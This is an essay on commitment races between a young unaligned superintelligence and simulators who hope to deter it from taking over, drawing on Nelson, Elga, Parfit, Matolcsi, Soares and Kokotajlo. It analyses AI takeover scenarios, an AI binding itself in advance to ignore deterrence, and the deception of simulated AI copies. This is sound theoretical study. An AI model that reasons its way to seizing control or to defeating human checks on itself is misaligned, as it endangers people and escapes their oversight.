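# Commitment races between a young superintelligence and those who would simulate it

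## How simulated punishment is supposed to deter an unaligned AI

An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and a superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Most work on the danger of an unaligned superintelligence is about how to avoid building one. A small body of theory, spread over philosophy papers, mailing lists and forum posts, is about whether anybody could still give an unaligned AI a reason to spare humanity once that effort has failed and the AI is able to take over the world.

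One possible deterrent relies on the AI's uncertainty about whether its world is real. Suppose that in some other course of events people solve alignment and flourish. With the help of an aligned superintelligence, they could run copies of the unaligned AIs that might have arisen instead, each in a simulated world, and penalize or reward every copy for how it treats the humans there. They would hope to influence a young AI that is just capable enough to take over the world but can't yet tell whether it lives in a simulation or in base reality, the world that is not a simulation.

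The problem is that both sides can make binding commitments. A young AI could rewrite itself to ignore threats before it learns of any simulators, and the simulators could commit to punishing it anyway. This creates a commitment race, in which each side does best if it commits first and leaves the other to adapt.

### Nelson's promise

The proposal goes back to a 2007 post by Rolf Nelson on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. In *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), Alexey Turchin calls it the most explicit of the early plans to control a future AI by sending it a message in advance.

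Nelson considered only two futures. In one, people build a strong aligned AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI in 2040 whose only goal is to work out some calculation C to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI has absorbed the Internet and invented self-replicating nanobots, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everybody as a side effect. By stipulation, nothing anyone does before 2040 can change the odds between these futures. What a person in 2007 can still do is make a loud and credible promise, and Nelson's ran as follows:

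1. If the aligned AI arrives, Nelson will wait for things to settle down, say until 2050, and then ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that the other future would have produced.
2. The copy will receive the beliefs, goals, inputs and observations that the original would have had, so that neither can reliably tell which of the two it is.
3. Nelson will run the copy up to the point where it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind.
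4. If the copy goes ahead, he will pull the plug and it will never calculate C. If it repents, rewrites its code to become friendly and calculates C in some harmless way, he will let it finish.

The rogue AI of 2040 has read the whole Internet, including this promise. If it is the original, it has nothing to fear, because nobody in its world can switch it off, but if it is the copy, it will lose the only thing it wants by destroying humanity. The two start from the same state and see the same things, so they will reason and decide alike, and the AI cannot plan for the copy to spare humanity while the original does as it pleases.

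The argument depends partly on the choice of goal. A calculation is the same wherever it runs, so a copy that finishes C inside a simulation has achieved what the original wants. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might not count simulated ones, and could then conclude that nothing it does in a simulation matters. C is also finite, so the AI can probably complete it without the Earth. Nelson's promise combines a penalty with a reward, whereas David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), relies mainly on the reward and would give planets to cooperative AIs.

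Nelson's blog posts of 2007, among them *Adam Elga on deterrence*, contain a worked example of how sure the AI must be that it is the copy. For the reward-maximizing AI in the example, a ruthless takeover, with no regard for people, has an expected value of 1. A "grudgingly friendly" takeover, in which the AI seizes control but leaves people a reasonable amount of autonomy, has an expected value of 0.999. Let p be the probability the AI gives to being the copy, which gets nothing if it behaves ruthlessly. Then ruthlessness is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p, and grudging friendliness is worth 0.999 in either case. The AI does better by sparing people whenever p exceeds 0.001. More generally, if ruthlessness is worth b to the original and friendliness is worth g to both, the threshold is 1 − g/b. An AI that can have almost everything else gives up little by sparing people, so even a small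 probability of being the copy can change its decision.

### Dr. Evil and self-locating uncertainty

Nelson wants to induce in the AI a state that Turchin calls "indexical uncertainty", which is doubt about self-locating beliefs. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) define these as beliefs that situate an agent at a location or a time, such as a belief about the hour formed by glancing at a watch. A person can know every fact about what the world contains and still not know which of its inhabitants she is, or what time it is.

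In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), three years before Nelson's message, the philosopher Adam Elga studied almost the same threat with a human target. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate's experiences are indistinguishable from his, and the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well; otherwise it will torture him.

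Dr. Evil might reply that he knows who he is and does not care what happens to duplicates. Elga thinks this is a mistake, because Dr. Evil's evidence for being Dr. Evil is his memories and present experience, and the duplicate has the same evidence. Elga therefore defends a principle he calls Indifference, under which two subjectively indistinguishable predicaments deserve equal credence (degree of belief) if they belong to the same possible world and differ only in who one is or what time it is. Dr. Evil should then give credence one half to being the duplicate, and he should surrender.

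The argument for exactly one half uses a coin. Researchers put a man named Al to sleep, toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Write HA for "heads, and I am Al", TD for "tails, and I am the duplicate", and so on. Elga makes three claims about the person who wakes:

- His credence in heads should be 10%.
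- It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al (HA or TA), because the toss had no bearing on the duplication.
- It should also stay at 10% if he learns only that either HA or TD is true.

The last two claims require HA/(HA + TA) = HA/(HA + TD), so TA and TD must be equal, at 45% each. HA is therefore 5%, which leaves 5% for HD. Being Al and being the duplicate each have a probability of 50%.

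Only the claim about HA or TD is controversial. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers wake only one of the two, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes knows that HA or TD is true. But someone would have woken in the same state whichever way the coin landed, so waking is no evidence about the coin. Azhar and colleagues object that this step is circular, since only someone who already accepts Indifference has grounds to take it. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Brian Weatherson (2005) objects that such principles confuse uncertainty, where the odds are unknown, with risk, where they are known, and that they tend to produce incoherent beliefs in paradoxical cases. These are serious objections to the figure of one half, but they weaken the threat less, because neither by itself restores Dr. Evil's certainty that he is the original, and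 a small p is enough if complying means giving up little.

A larger difference between Elga's case and Nelson's is that Dr. Evil and his duplicate share a possible world, while Nelson's two AIs do not. If alignment succeeds, the only rogue AI that ever runs is the copy, and if it fails, the only one is the original. Elga limits his principle, Indifference, to predicaments within a single world. He calls the unrestricted version absurd because it would oblige everyone to give even odds to being a brain in a vat. Nelson's AI is partly unsure which history is actual, and Indifference doesn't apply to that uncertainty. The AI also has to estimate how likely people were to solve alignment and then keep the promise.

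Nelson's blog gets around this with another coin toss. Alice and Bob both offer to build an aligned AI. One would succeed and the other would produce the rogue AI by mistake, but nobody can tell in advance which. Suppose Alice would succeed. They toss a coin to decide who builds it, and Alice announces beforehand that her AI will simulate the one Bob would have built. The rogue AI then runs with the same inputs either way, as an original if Bob wins and as a simulation if Alice wins.

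Nelson models the AI in this story as a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs each hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that would generate its observations. Each extra bit halves the probability. A threshold of one in a thousand corresponds to about ten bits, so the agent will spare people as long as the program for "Alice won" is no more than about ten bits longer than the program for "Bob won". Nelson thought the programs would differ mainly in how they pick the agent out of its world, as something like the second powerful AI to exist instead of the first.

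Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion. If Indifference is right, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation beforehand, each in a state matching his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. When he read the message, he should then think he is probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could have countered in advance with thousands of brains that suffer for not surrendering, and Dr. Evil could have answered with millions. It bothered Elga that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". When Nelson came across the paper in December 2007, he guessed that Elga, if asked, would admit that he would not let himself be deterred.

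### A promise with its terms left blank

Nelson did not trust himself to find the most effective promise, so he made a second-order promise. In 2050, he would ask the aligned AI which of all the concrete promises he could have made in 2007 would have done most to turn a rogue AI friendly. He would then keep that promise as if he had made it in 2007.

A later version, the Open Promise, which appeared on Nelson's blog in November 2007, limits what the aligned AI may pick. Keeping the promise must require no action before superhuman AI arrives and no more than about a hundred-thousandth of people's resources afterwards. It must not require anything that the society of that time considers blatantly unethical, such as inflicting pain on simulated beings if there are rules against that. The public pledge must also be worth making, and lowering the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to just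 under 49.9995% would be enough. If no promise meets these conditions, nobody is obliged to do anything.

A rogue AI in 2040 cannot look up the terms of such a promise, so it has to work out what an aligned superintelligence would choose. That superintelligence makes its choice with access to the rogue AI's full design. The threat is public in 2007, but its terms are not set until 2050, so it is unclear when the threat is made.

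### Commitment and the game of Chicken

By 2050, the people who made the promise are safe and have no rogue AI to deter. Building a copy and switching it off would use up resources and rescue nobody, and a sufficiently clever AI can foresee that they will notice this. Nelson himself raises the possibility in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), where he says that people might no longer want to follow through by then, or might meet a vaguely worded obligation in the most convenient way, with no effect.

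The simulators need a commitment, which is a change that an agent makes to itself or its situation so that it will later act in a set way even if it then prefers not to. The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each may swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 for the humiliation and the other gets +1. If neither swerves, both get −1000. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

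Now one driver pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window. She wins just by giving up her option to swerve, because the other driver must now choose between swerving (−1) and crashing (−1000). This works only if he sees her do it while he can still steer; if he has just thrown out his own wheel, they crash.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) applies this example to any agent that considers only the expected consequences of its actions from now on. He calls such agents consequentialists, in a narrower sense than the usual one in ethics, and describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten whoever is likely to give in and give in to whoever has credibly committed themselves. In everyday life reputation limits this, since a child who hands over lunch money today will face the same demand tomorrow. Kokotajlo argues that a consequentialist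 gains a great deal by committing before the others do when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little.

### How decision theories handle threats

How an agent responds to threats, and whether it carries out its own, depends on how it makes decisions. Philosophers have developed several theories of decision-making, three of which recur in the debate about simulators.

An agent that follows causal decision theory picks the action whose effects it expects to be best. It gives in to a threatener who has already made an irrevocable commitment, because giving in causes the better outcome. Its own threats are weak, since carrying out a threat that has already failed causes only further loss. Nelson's promise can work on a causal decider if it thinks that it may be the simulated copy and that attacking humans would then get it switched off. But a causal decider in Nelson's own position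 in 2050 would not run the copy unless it had bound itself to do so beforehand.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by how good an outcome it should expect given that it takes that action, whether or not the action causes the outcome. This can give simulators a reason to carry out the punishment if they care about other parts of reality where alignment failed, because their decision to punish is evidence that AIs there expected punishment and behaved accordingly. The theory also gives the AI a way to escape the threat. Nelson, in *Things that could go wrong* (2007), notes that an AI using something like this theory might decide to create many simulated copies of itself. He does not explain the reasoning, but it is presumably the brain race again, in which an AI that resolves to make a million copies of itself has grounds to think it is one of those, and not the one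 the simulators made.

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations, even when those observations make the policy look bad. Before anyone knew whether alignment would succeed, "if it succeeds, run the copies and punish the ones that attack" may have looked like a good policy, so updateless simulators would carry it out in 2050 without needing a separate commitment. Nelson's 2012 list allows for an aligned AI that spends resources on deterrence because of its decision theory, even against the wishes of the people around it. A threatened AI that is updateless can use the same reasoning to refuse to give in. If threateners check in advance whether a threat would work, an agent with a policy of never giving in receives fewer threats. Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making a bunch of commitments all at once. When both parties are updateless, each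 may have a policy that would have worked well if the other had yielded, and the theory does not settle which of them should have yielded.

### The two rival commitments

The young AI's move is to bind itself to ignore threats, ideally before it knows whether anyone is making one. Nelson's 2012 list includes an AI that regards this whole method as coercion and, as a matter of policy, ignores it or retaliates. The simulators' counter is to bind themselves to punish every AI that harms humans, including an AI that has put itself beyond the reach of threats. The possible combinations resemble those in Chicken:

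| | Simulators have not bound themselves | Simulators have bound themselves to punish |
|---|---|---|
| **AI has not bound itself** | The AI has to guess whether anyone would follow through | The AI spares humanity if it thinks a simulation likely enough |
| **AI has bound itself to ignore threats** | The AI takes over, and the simulators have no reason to punish its copies | Standoff: the AI takes over, and the simulators punish its copies for nothing |

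Each side wants to commit first so that the other will adjust. Humans can go first in calendar time, since Nelson published his promise decades before the AI he imagined. An objection from 2010 is that the AI moves first instead, because it can rewrite itself before it looks at the outside world, so anyone who simulates it will find the commitment already made.

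## Threats, warnings and offers

The 2010 objection works only if the AI's commitment covers what the simulators do. A commenter replying to it pointed out that it rests on two assumptions: that every AI would rewrite itself to ignore threats from everybody, including agents it considers irrational, and that any simulation built for deterrence counts as a threat. The commenter asked why anyone should believe either, and what the objector meant by "threat". The second assumption matters a lot because an AI that has bound itself to ignore threats can still respond to everything else. If the simulators are making it an offer, the AI gains nothing by binding itself first, so there is no race.

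### Who loses if the speaker follows through

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers someone who says he will do X unless you do Y. Parfit calls this a warning if doing X would be worse for you but not for him, and a threat if it would be worse for both of you. A landlord who says he will let your flat to somebody else unless you pay the rent is giving a warning. If he says he will burn the building down with both of you inside unless you pay, he is making a threat.

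Parfit calls someone a threat-fulfiller if he always carries out his threats, even when he knows that this will be worse for him, and a threat-ignorer if he always ignores threats, even when this will be worse for him. He imagines people who cannot deceive each other about their dispositions and who otherwise never do what they expect to be worse for themselves. A threat-fulfiller does very well among such people because everybody believes his threats. He can demand the largest share of any joint profit by refusing to cooperate for less, and at worst he can enslave people by threatening to destroy them along with himself. They can defend themselves by visibly becoming threat-ignorers. The threat-fulfiller can then foresee that his threat would fail and that he would carry it out at a loss, so he doesn't make it.

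This defence does nothing against warnings. The landlord is content to let the flat to somebody else, so a tenant who is known never to give in loses the flat. Parfit remarks that the strong can exploit the weak with warnings alone, because the strong may lose nothing by harming the weak for refusing. This matters for a young AI because simulators have about as much power over a copy they are running as anyone could have.

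Ignoring threats also can't do more than prevent a loss. Someone who only ignores threats never ends up better off than if there had been no threat-fulfillers, so he has no reason to extend the policy to proposals from which he would gain. But Parfit's definitions of threats and warnings don't put such proposals in a separate category. By these definitions, an employer who won't pay you unless you work is giving you a warning, because not paying you is worse for you and no worse for the employer.

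### The baseline and the motive

Two further tests help separate offers from threats and warnings. The baseline test is whether the AI is worse off than if the simulators had never taken an interest in it. The motive test is whether the simulators would do the same thing if they expected no AI to comply.

The motive matters because a reputation for ignoring threats protects you only from people who would leave you alone if they knew about it. But motive alone doesn't distinguish a threat from an offer, since a shopkeeper also stocks the shelves only because he expects customers. The clearest threats are those where the victim is worse off because the other party took an interest in them, and the other party would lose interest if it knew the victim would refuse.

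Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organization, applied both tests in a comment under Matolcsi's post. He argued that an AI of a certain kind would be better off if the simulators had never made their proposal, and that the simulators would have no reason to make it if the AI were the sort to refuse. He called the proposal a "technical-threat".

### Switching off a simulated AI

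Running a copy uses hardware and energy, so Nelson's simulators may well save resources by switching off one that attacks humanity. By Parfit's definition, their promise to do so is then a warning, and a threat-ignorer would have no policy against heeding it. But the simulators built the copy only to see what it would do, and building it took a lot of resources. If the action is "run a copy, and switch it off if it attacks", then following through leaves both sides worse off, and the same promise is a threat. The motive test also gives different answers for the two actions. Simulators who expected every AI to attack would still switch off a copy they already had, but they wouldn't have made one.

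The baseline test is harder to apply here because the copy would not exist without the simulators. In Nelson's figures, a ruthless takeover by the original is worth 1 and sparing people is worth 0.999. Let q be the probability that people solve alignment, and suppose they run one copy if they do.

- An AI that counts both futures expects 1 − q without the simulators, since it takes over in one future and never runs in the other. With the simulators it can have 0.999 in both. It is better off for their interest whenever q exceeds 0.001.
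- An AI that looks only at its own prospects, given that it is already running, would be sure of being the original if there were no simulators, and would expect 1. With them it can get 0.999 at most, so it is worse off.

The same words are an offer to the first AI and a threat to the second. An updateless agent sees them as an offer, provided it values what its copy achieves as much as what the original achieves. An AI that counts only real paperclips places no value on a copy being allowed to live in its simulation, so sparing people would only leave it with fewer real paperclips.

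### Ten planets or a server

Matolcsi tries to avoid this problem by having the simulators offer planets in the real universe. They watch how a young AI treats the humans in its simulated world. If the AI leaves those humans to live freely on Earth and binds itself never to harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. The AI must do both before it starts testing whether its world is a simulation. It may use the planets as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture sentient beings.

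The offer depends on how the AI behaves. The simulators deduct from the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI kills during its takeover, but would still give it two if it permanently left some human population alive and free. They would also give it two if it killed everybody but kept their uploaded minds running in a virtual environment, as long as those minds had experiences like the originals'. They would add ten if the AI improved Earth in ways that both they and the inhabitants approved of. If the AI refuses the offer, it gets no planets, and the simulators stop it and usually give it a server to run on.

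Suppose an AI wants as many real paperclips as possible, and let p be the probability that it is in such a simulation. Complying costs it one planet with probability 1 − p and gains it ten with probability p, so it should comply if p is greater than 1/11. If it refuses, it has as many paperclips as it would have had if the simulators had never existed, so the scheme is an offer by the baseline test. By Parfit's definition it is a warning, because the simulators lose nothing by keeping their planets. An AI that ignores threats can accept it in either case. The simulators would not run the scheme if they expected every AI to refuse, but the shopkeeper would not offer goods he expected every customer to refuse either.

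The result changes for an AI that cares only about what happens to itself. It could count on the whole reachable universe if there were no simulators, but with them it probably has to choose between ten planets and a server. The copy has little reason to complain, since it would otherwise never have run, but the AI doesn't know that it is the copy.

The difficulty is greater in a variant that Matolcsi designed for AIs that want only to survive or to finish a limited task. A copy that hands power to a successor aligned with humanity is certain to survive. One that merely leaves people alone has a 50% chance of surviving, and one that harms them unnecessarily has at most a 25% chance. He chose these odds partly on moral grounds and partly so that the bargain would not count as a threat, since even the worst-behaved copy has gained something by being created.

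To see this from the AI's side, suppose that it is 90% sure it is a copy, and that the original would survive whatever it did. Its chance of survival is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about 33%, if it harms people, 55% if it leaves them alone, and close to 100% if it hands over power. Without simulators, its chance would have been close to 100% in any case, so even by giving up the universe it can only get back what it would have had anyway. Matolcsi later agreed that this variant would probably fail, but on the different grounds that others could run simulations of the same AI and make their own demands.

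### Torture and misery

Torture is the easiest case to classify as a threat. It would leave the simulators worse off, and the copy worse off than if it had never existed, and decent people would do it only for its effect on others. Matolcsi rejects it mainly because it is wrong, and adds that a smart AI might refuse to give in to it anyway. The tests give different results only if the simulators are sadists. Torturing the copy is then no loss to them, so by Parfit's definition they are giving a warning rather than making a threat. Since they would do it whether or not anyone complied, the AI can't discourage them by refusing.

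Some AIs might suffer merely by existing. Matolcsi imagines one whose misery is proportional to the share of the universe that is not yet paperclips, but which still wants to live so it can make more. He would not create such a being, because he believes that anyone who creates a mind must make sure it ends up glad to exist. This leaves a gap in the deterrent, because an AI that finds itself miserable can infer that nobody with his principles is simulating it and that it can safely kill everyone.

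Simulators could close the gap by creating miserable AIs after all. These AIs would be worse off than if nobody had made them, and the simulators would make them only to influence others, so the scheme is a threat by the baseline and motive tests. It doesn't fit Parfit's definition, which requires an "unless", because the misery begins before the AI has decided anything and obedient copies suffer it too. Matolcsi finds it plausible that a miserable AI would see the whole practice as a threat and refuse to give in, but he is less sure of this than of the moral objection.

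| | Cost to the simulators of following through | Is the AI worse off than without them? | Would they do it if they expected no compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switching off a copy** | None once it is running (warning); considerable if they count building it (threat) | Depends on whether it counts the future in which only the copy runs | They would switch it off, but would not have built it |
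| **Ten planets or a server** | None for withholding the planets (warning) | No, if it cares about the world at large; yes, if only about its own prospects | No |
| **Torture** | Some (threat), unless they enjoy it | Yes | No, unless they enjoy it |
| **Miserable AIs** | The definition does not fit, as the harm is unconditional | Yes | No |

### Soares's case against the schemes

Matolcsi wrote his post in response to a 2022 essay in which Soares argued that decision theory won't save people from an unaligned superintelligence. Soares starts from the premise that such an AI makes a deal only if doing so gets it more of what it wants. It doesn't cooperate out of a sense of kinship with other good reasoners.

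He first considers an AI that wants paperclips in the real world. People ask it for half the universe, and promise to use that half to run many copies of it and give 1% of the universe to the copies that agree. The AI would end up with 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 of the universe in paperclips if it agreed, but the whole universe if it refused. It also knows that if it refuses, nobody will have the resources to run the copies. So it refuses, however many copies people say they will run.

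Soares next considers an AI that cares only about its own sensory rewards. In the few futures where people survive, they could run so many copies of the AI that it is almost sure it is one of them, and give zero reward to every copy that betrays them. Soares regards this as a threat, because people would be spending their own resources to make the AI worse off in the hope of changing its behaviour. If the AI is the sort that gives in, it can expect there to be many copies of it, which get half the full reward on average. If it is known not to give in, there will very probably be only one of it, with the full reward.

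He adds that giving in would attract worse threats. An AI that yields to anyone who seems too stubborn or too stupid to back down gives other agents a reason to damage their own minds in that way and hide the traces. In his view, people who defend their threat by saying it might work have already lost, because they are admitting that they would drop it if they knew it wouldn't work.

Matolcsi accepts most of this. He agrees that nobody can get half a universe by offering less than half a universe, and that threats of torture are wrong and probably useless, but says he proposes neither. He asks the AI for one planet in exchange for ten, which would come from a future in which people solved alignment by ordinary means. He thinks most AIs would be glad that the simulators had created other versions of them. Soares first answered with another calculation in which the AI gives up the universe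 for a small reward. He withdrew that argument against the one-planet version after another commenter pointed out that the AI keeps everything else.

Soares's remaining objection is that the successful futures have to provide the resources to save the failed ones, and he suspects that far too few futures succeed. If humanity is 75 even-odds coincidences away from success, he calculates, the survivors could barely provide the others with a single star, even by giving up everything they own. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are so low. He also thinks the relevant chance is that of success for any civilization roughly like ours, starting perhaps 200 years ago, since its people would probably come up with the same proposal.

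He concedes that the AI may lose more than a planet, because leaving people alive could delay its expansion into space while galaxies drift out of reach. He estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe, and he would offer it more than that. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* includes a case in which no such offer is enough: an AI that values every additional share of the cosmos equally, and for which even a small change of behaviour carries a large minimum loss or risk. Such an AI would refuse because the deal is bad for it, so it would not need a commitment to refuse.

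Soares's other remaining objection is that the simulations add nothing. An AI that cares about the world at large can weigh the payment without asking how many copies of itself exist, while one that cares about its own experiences, added up over its copies, will treat the scheme as a technical threat and ignore it. Matolcsi partly agrees. He says that for an updateless AI that maximizes expected utility, running a million copies and paying each ten planets is no better than running one and paying it ten million. He keeps the copies for AIs that reason less well, as people do, and he thinks the first AI to take over may be one of these. This is a reasonable hope, but it undercuts his claim that he is threatening nobody. The AIs that respond to the number of copies are largely those that worry about which one they are, and the simulators' existence is bad news for them.

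Soares and Matolcsi began to arrange a bet on part of the dispute, to be settled by judges, but Soares conceded before they placed it. He had argued that simulators could not pay for people in a failed future because they could not work out exactly which AIs had arisen there. He now accepted that an AI should take the deal as long as the simulations are convincing, but he still thought hiding was pointless. The simulators could approach an AI openly, buy its makers for one star and give them a second, instead of disguising themselves and paying two stars to an AI that gives its makers one. Few would call the open offer a threat, but it requires the buyers to reach the AI in person. Matolcsi therefore wants to keep some disguised simulations for people whose AI never meets a friendly neighbour.

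### Fooling a young AI

Even a generous offer can be a trick, and two commenters on Matolcsi's post criticized its scheme on those grounds. One predicted that mature superintelligences will retaliate against anyone who fools "nascent" ones. The other compared the scheme to tossing a coin, looking at the result and then inviting somebody to bet on it.

Matolcsi answered that he offers only deals that are good for the AI by its own standards, and that he wouldn't call this fooling it. He runs many copies to reach AIs that would otherwise miss a worthwhile bargain, not to make them act against their interests. He admits that the variant for AIs that want only to survive comes closest to a trick, because the AI hands everything to humanity even though other simulators, or the AI itself, could have promised it something similar.

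The comparison with the coin is unfair in one respect. The simulators know something that the copy doesn't, but a copy that accepts gains ten planets. The original is the one that gives something up and gets nothing in its own world, and no simulator is deceiving it. Matolcsi's plan still involves a good deal of deception. He suggests surrounding some copies with a universe much smaller than the real one, so that they expect rich simulators. He also suggests tampering with some copies' reasoning so that they underestimate humanity's chance of solving alignment, which would give a real AI grounds to distrust its own low estimate. He is unsure whether the tampering would be ethical. A powerful AI that learned of it might reasonably consider it an attack on the copy, whatever the copy received in return.

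To answer the 2010 question, a simulation built for deterrence need not be a threat by any of the three tests. But the AI, not the simulators, chooses the definition of a threat in its commitment, and it may choose a broad one. Nelson's 2007 list, *Things that could go wrong*, includes an AI with a built-in goal of never letting itself be manipulated by rewards or punishments, even where this would serve its other goals. Such an AI would turn down the offer of ten planets as well as resist the threat of torture. A narrower definition would let it accept the planets, but it would then have to recognize a threat disguised as an offer while it is still young and knows very little about who might be making one.

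## What binding first means when one side can simulate the other

Calendar dates are a poor guide to who binds first here. By date, Nelson is easily first, since he made his promise in 2007, the rogue AI arrives in 2040, and the aligned AI runs the copy in 2050. But the copy makes its choice in 2050 while believing that the year is 2040, and the original and the simulators belong to different courses of events, so neither acts before the other the way one chess player moves before another.

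Two other orders matter more. The order of learning concerns what each side knows about the other when it chooses, and logical order concerns whose decision depends on whose.

### The order of learning

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo says that "first" and "later" do not refer to clock time. Each agent learns about the others on its own timeline and makes choices as it goes, including choices to commit. At any point, a consequentialist in his narrow sense gives in to whatever commitments it has learned about so far. An agent therefore wins the race if it binds itself before it knows what the other will do, and the other learns of this while still able to adapt.

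Kokotajlo thinks the advantage of going first is general, appearing when one agent can hurt another, when two agents divide a pie, and when they have to settle on one of several stable arrangements that they rank differently. It applies as much to commitments that protect an agent from exploitation as to those that exploit others. Repeated dealings don't always remove it. If both players start out assuming that one of them will forever punish any departure from her favourite arrangement, she gets that arrangement. An early, credible commitment is one way to create that assumption.

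His account also explains why becoming updateless resembles making many commitments at once. An ordinary commitment settles what an agent will do in one kind of situation. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the original statement of the updateless approach, describes an agent that receives an input X and considers every output Y it could return. For each Y, it assigns a probability P(E) to each history E the world could have if it returned Y, then adds up P(E) × U(E), where U(E) is how much it values E. It returns the Y with the highest total. It never explicitly revises its beliefs in light of X. Even after learning that somebody has threatened it, it still counts the histories in which nobody did, and a policy of refusing may do very well in those.

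An updateless agent chooses its response to every situation using the beliefs it held when it became updateless. If at that point it expected to meet agents that would simulate it and give in, its policy is to make demands on them. If it already believed that someone had bound himself to carry out a threat, its policy is to give in. A young AI that becomes updateless before it has thought about simulators could therefore treat them quite differently from one that becomes updateless an hour later, after concluding that they have bound themselves.

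One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that an updateless agent need not hurry. When a threat arrives, it can work out what it would have committed to if it had thought of the threat beforehand, and do that. This would help simulators who only start thinking about punishment in 2050. Kokotajlo replied that if the agent imagines committing with everything it knows now, it will know the threat is coming and will give in. To resist, it must leave out some of its knowledge, and he knew of no satisfactory rule for what to leave out.

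### Logical order

Learning about a commitment is different from letting it affect your decision. Kokotajlo mentions a board game in which a friend announced a commitment to make him lose if he made a certain move. Kokotajlo heard this before he moved, and made the move anyway. Announcing his commitment first gave the friend no advantage, because Kokotajlo's decision didn't depend on it.

An earlier decision can also depend on a later one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if he is quite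 sure that the AI will pay.

The researcher acts first in time. An AI that follows causal decision theory then pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But the researcher acts on a prediction of what the AI will do, and he would never release the virus if the AI were the sort that refuses. The AI's decision therefore comes first in logical order, but a causal decider gets no benefit from this because it treats the release as settled.

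Two decisions can also be tied without either affecting the other. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two identical deterministic programs that play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Because the programs are identical, one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Nelson's original and its copy are tied in this way across ten years, which is how simulators in 2050 can find out what an AI in 2040 would have done.

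Logical order is harder to define than order by date or by learning. To say that the researcher's decision depends on the AI's, one has to say what he would have done if the AI's program had returned "refuse". But the program is fixed and returns "pay", so this means supposing that a calculation has a different answer from its actual one. Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of such suppositions.

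*On Functional Decision Theory* criticizes functional decision theory, which was proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and calls its recommendations in blackmail cases "insane". The theory requires agents to suppose mathematical falsehoods. The paper asks why an agent shouldn't make a more ordinary supposition instead, that it is the kind of agent that makes this choice in this problem. When one party runs the other and reacts to the result, both suppositions seem to give the same answer about which party binds first. It is less clear that they agree when the parties can only reason about each other.

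### What each side gains by going first

A small game with invented payoffs illustrates the stakes. The AI can yield by sparing humanity, or ignore the simulators and take everything. The simulators can punish an AI that ignores them, or relent. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first, then the simulators'.

| | Simulators punish if ignored | Simulators relent |
|---|---|---|
| **AI yields** | 9, 10 | 9, 10 |
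| **AI ignores** | 0, −1 | 10, 0 |

If the AI yields, it gives up a tenth of what it could have, and the simulators get 10 because they care about the people whom AIs of this kind would otherwise kill. Punishing leaves the simulators worse off by 1 and, by that stage, gains them nothing.

- If the AI visibly binds itself first, the simulators have to choose between −1 and 0. They relent, and the result is (10, 0).
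- If the simulators visibly bind themselves first, the AI has to choose between 0 and 9. It yields, and the result is (9, 10).
- If both bind themselves without seeing what the other has done, the result is the standoff, (0, −1).

Going first is worth only 1 to the AI, which gets 10 instead of 9, but it is worth 10 to the simulators. The simulators should also accept a bigger gamble. Suppose the AI can't see whether the simulators have bound themselves and puts the probability at q. Ignoring them is worth 10 × (1 − q), which is more than 9 only if q is below 1/10. Suppose instead that the simulators can't see whether the AI has bound itself and put that probability at r. If an unbound AI would yield to them, binding themselves is worth 10 × (1 − r) − r, or 10 − 11r. They would get 0 without a commitment, so they gain by binding themselves as long as r is below 10/11, even if they think the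 AI has probably bound itself already.

This depends on punishment being cheap. If it cost them 90 instead of 1, they should bind themselves only if r were below 1/10.

The table also treats the AI as certain to be the copy. By the same arithmetic as in Nelson's 2007 example, an AI that puts its probability p of being the copy below 1/10 will ignore the simulators whatever they have done, so neither side gains by committing first. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post made the general point that a victim will give up no more than the harm it faces, however skilled the bargainer. The expected harm here is 10p, so simulators who go first could demand a sacrifice of almost 5 points if p were 1/2, but less than half a point if p were 1/20.

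### The objection of May 2010

In May 2010, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, argued that Nelson's deterrent fails because the AI gets to go first. Repeating the argument some months later, the commenter said it still sounded neat but might not be correct. It has three premises:

1. The AI can modify itself before it looks at the outside world, so that it no longer understands threats of this kind.
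2. A faithful simulation of the AI reproduces the modification.
3. Simulators who see the modification gain nothing by punishing the copy, so they don't punish it.

If all three are true, the AI is the first mover inside the simulation. The simulators built the copy to find out how it would respond to their threat, and they discover that, before it knew of them, it had made itself unable to respond. In the table, the result is (10, 0).

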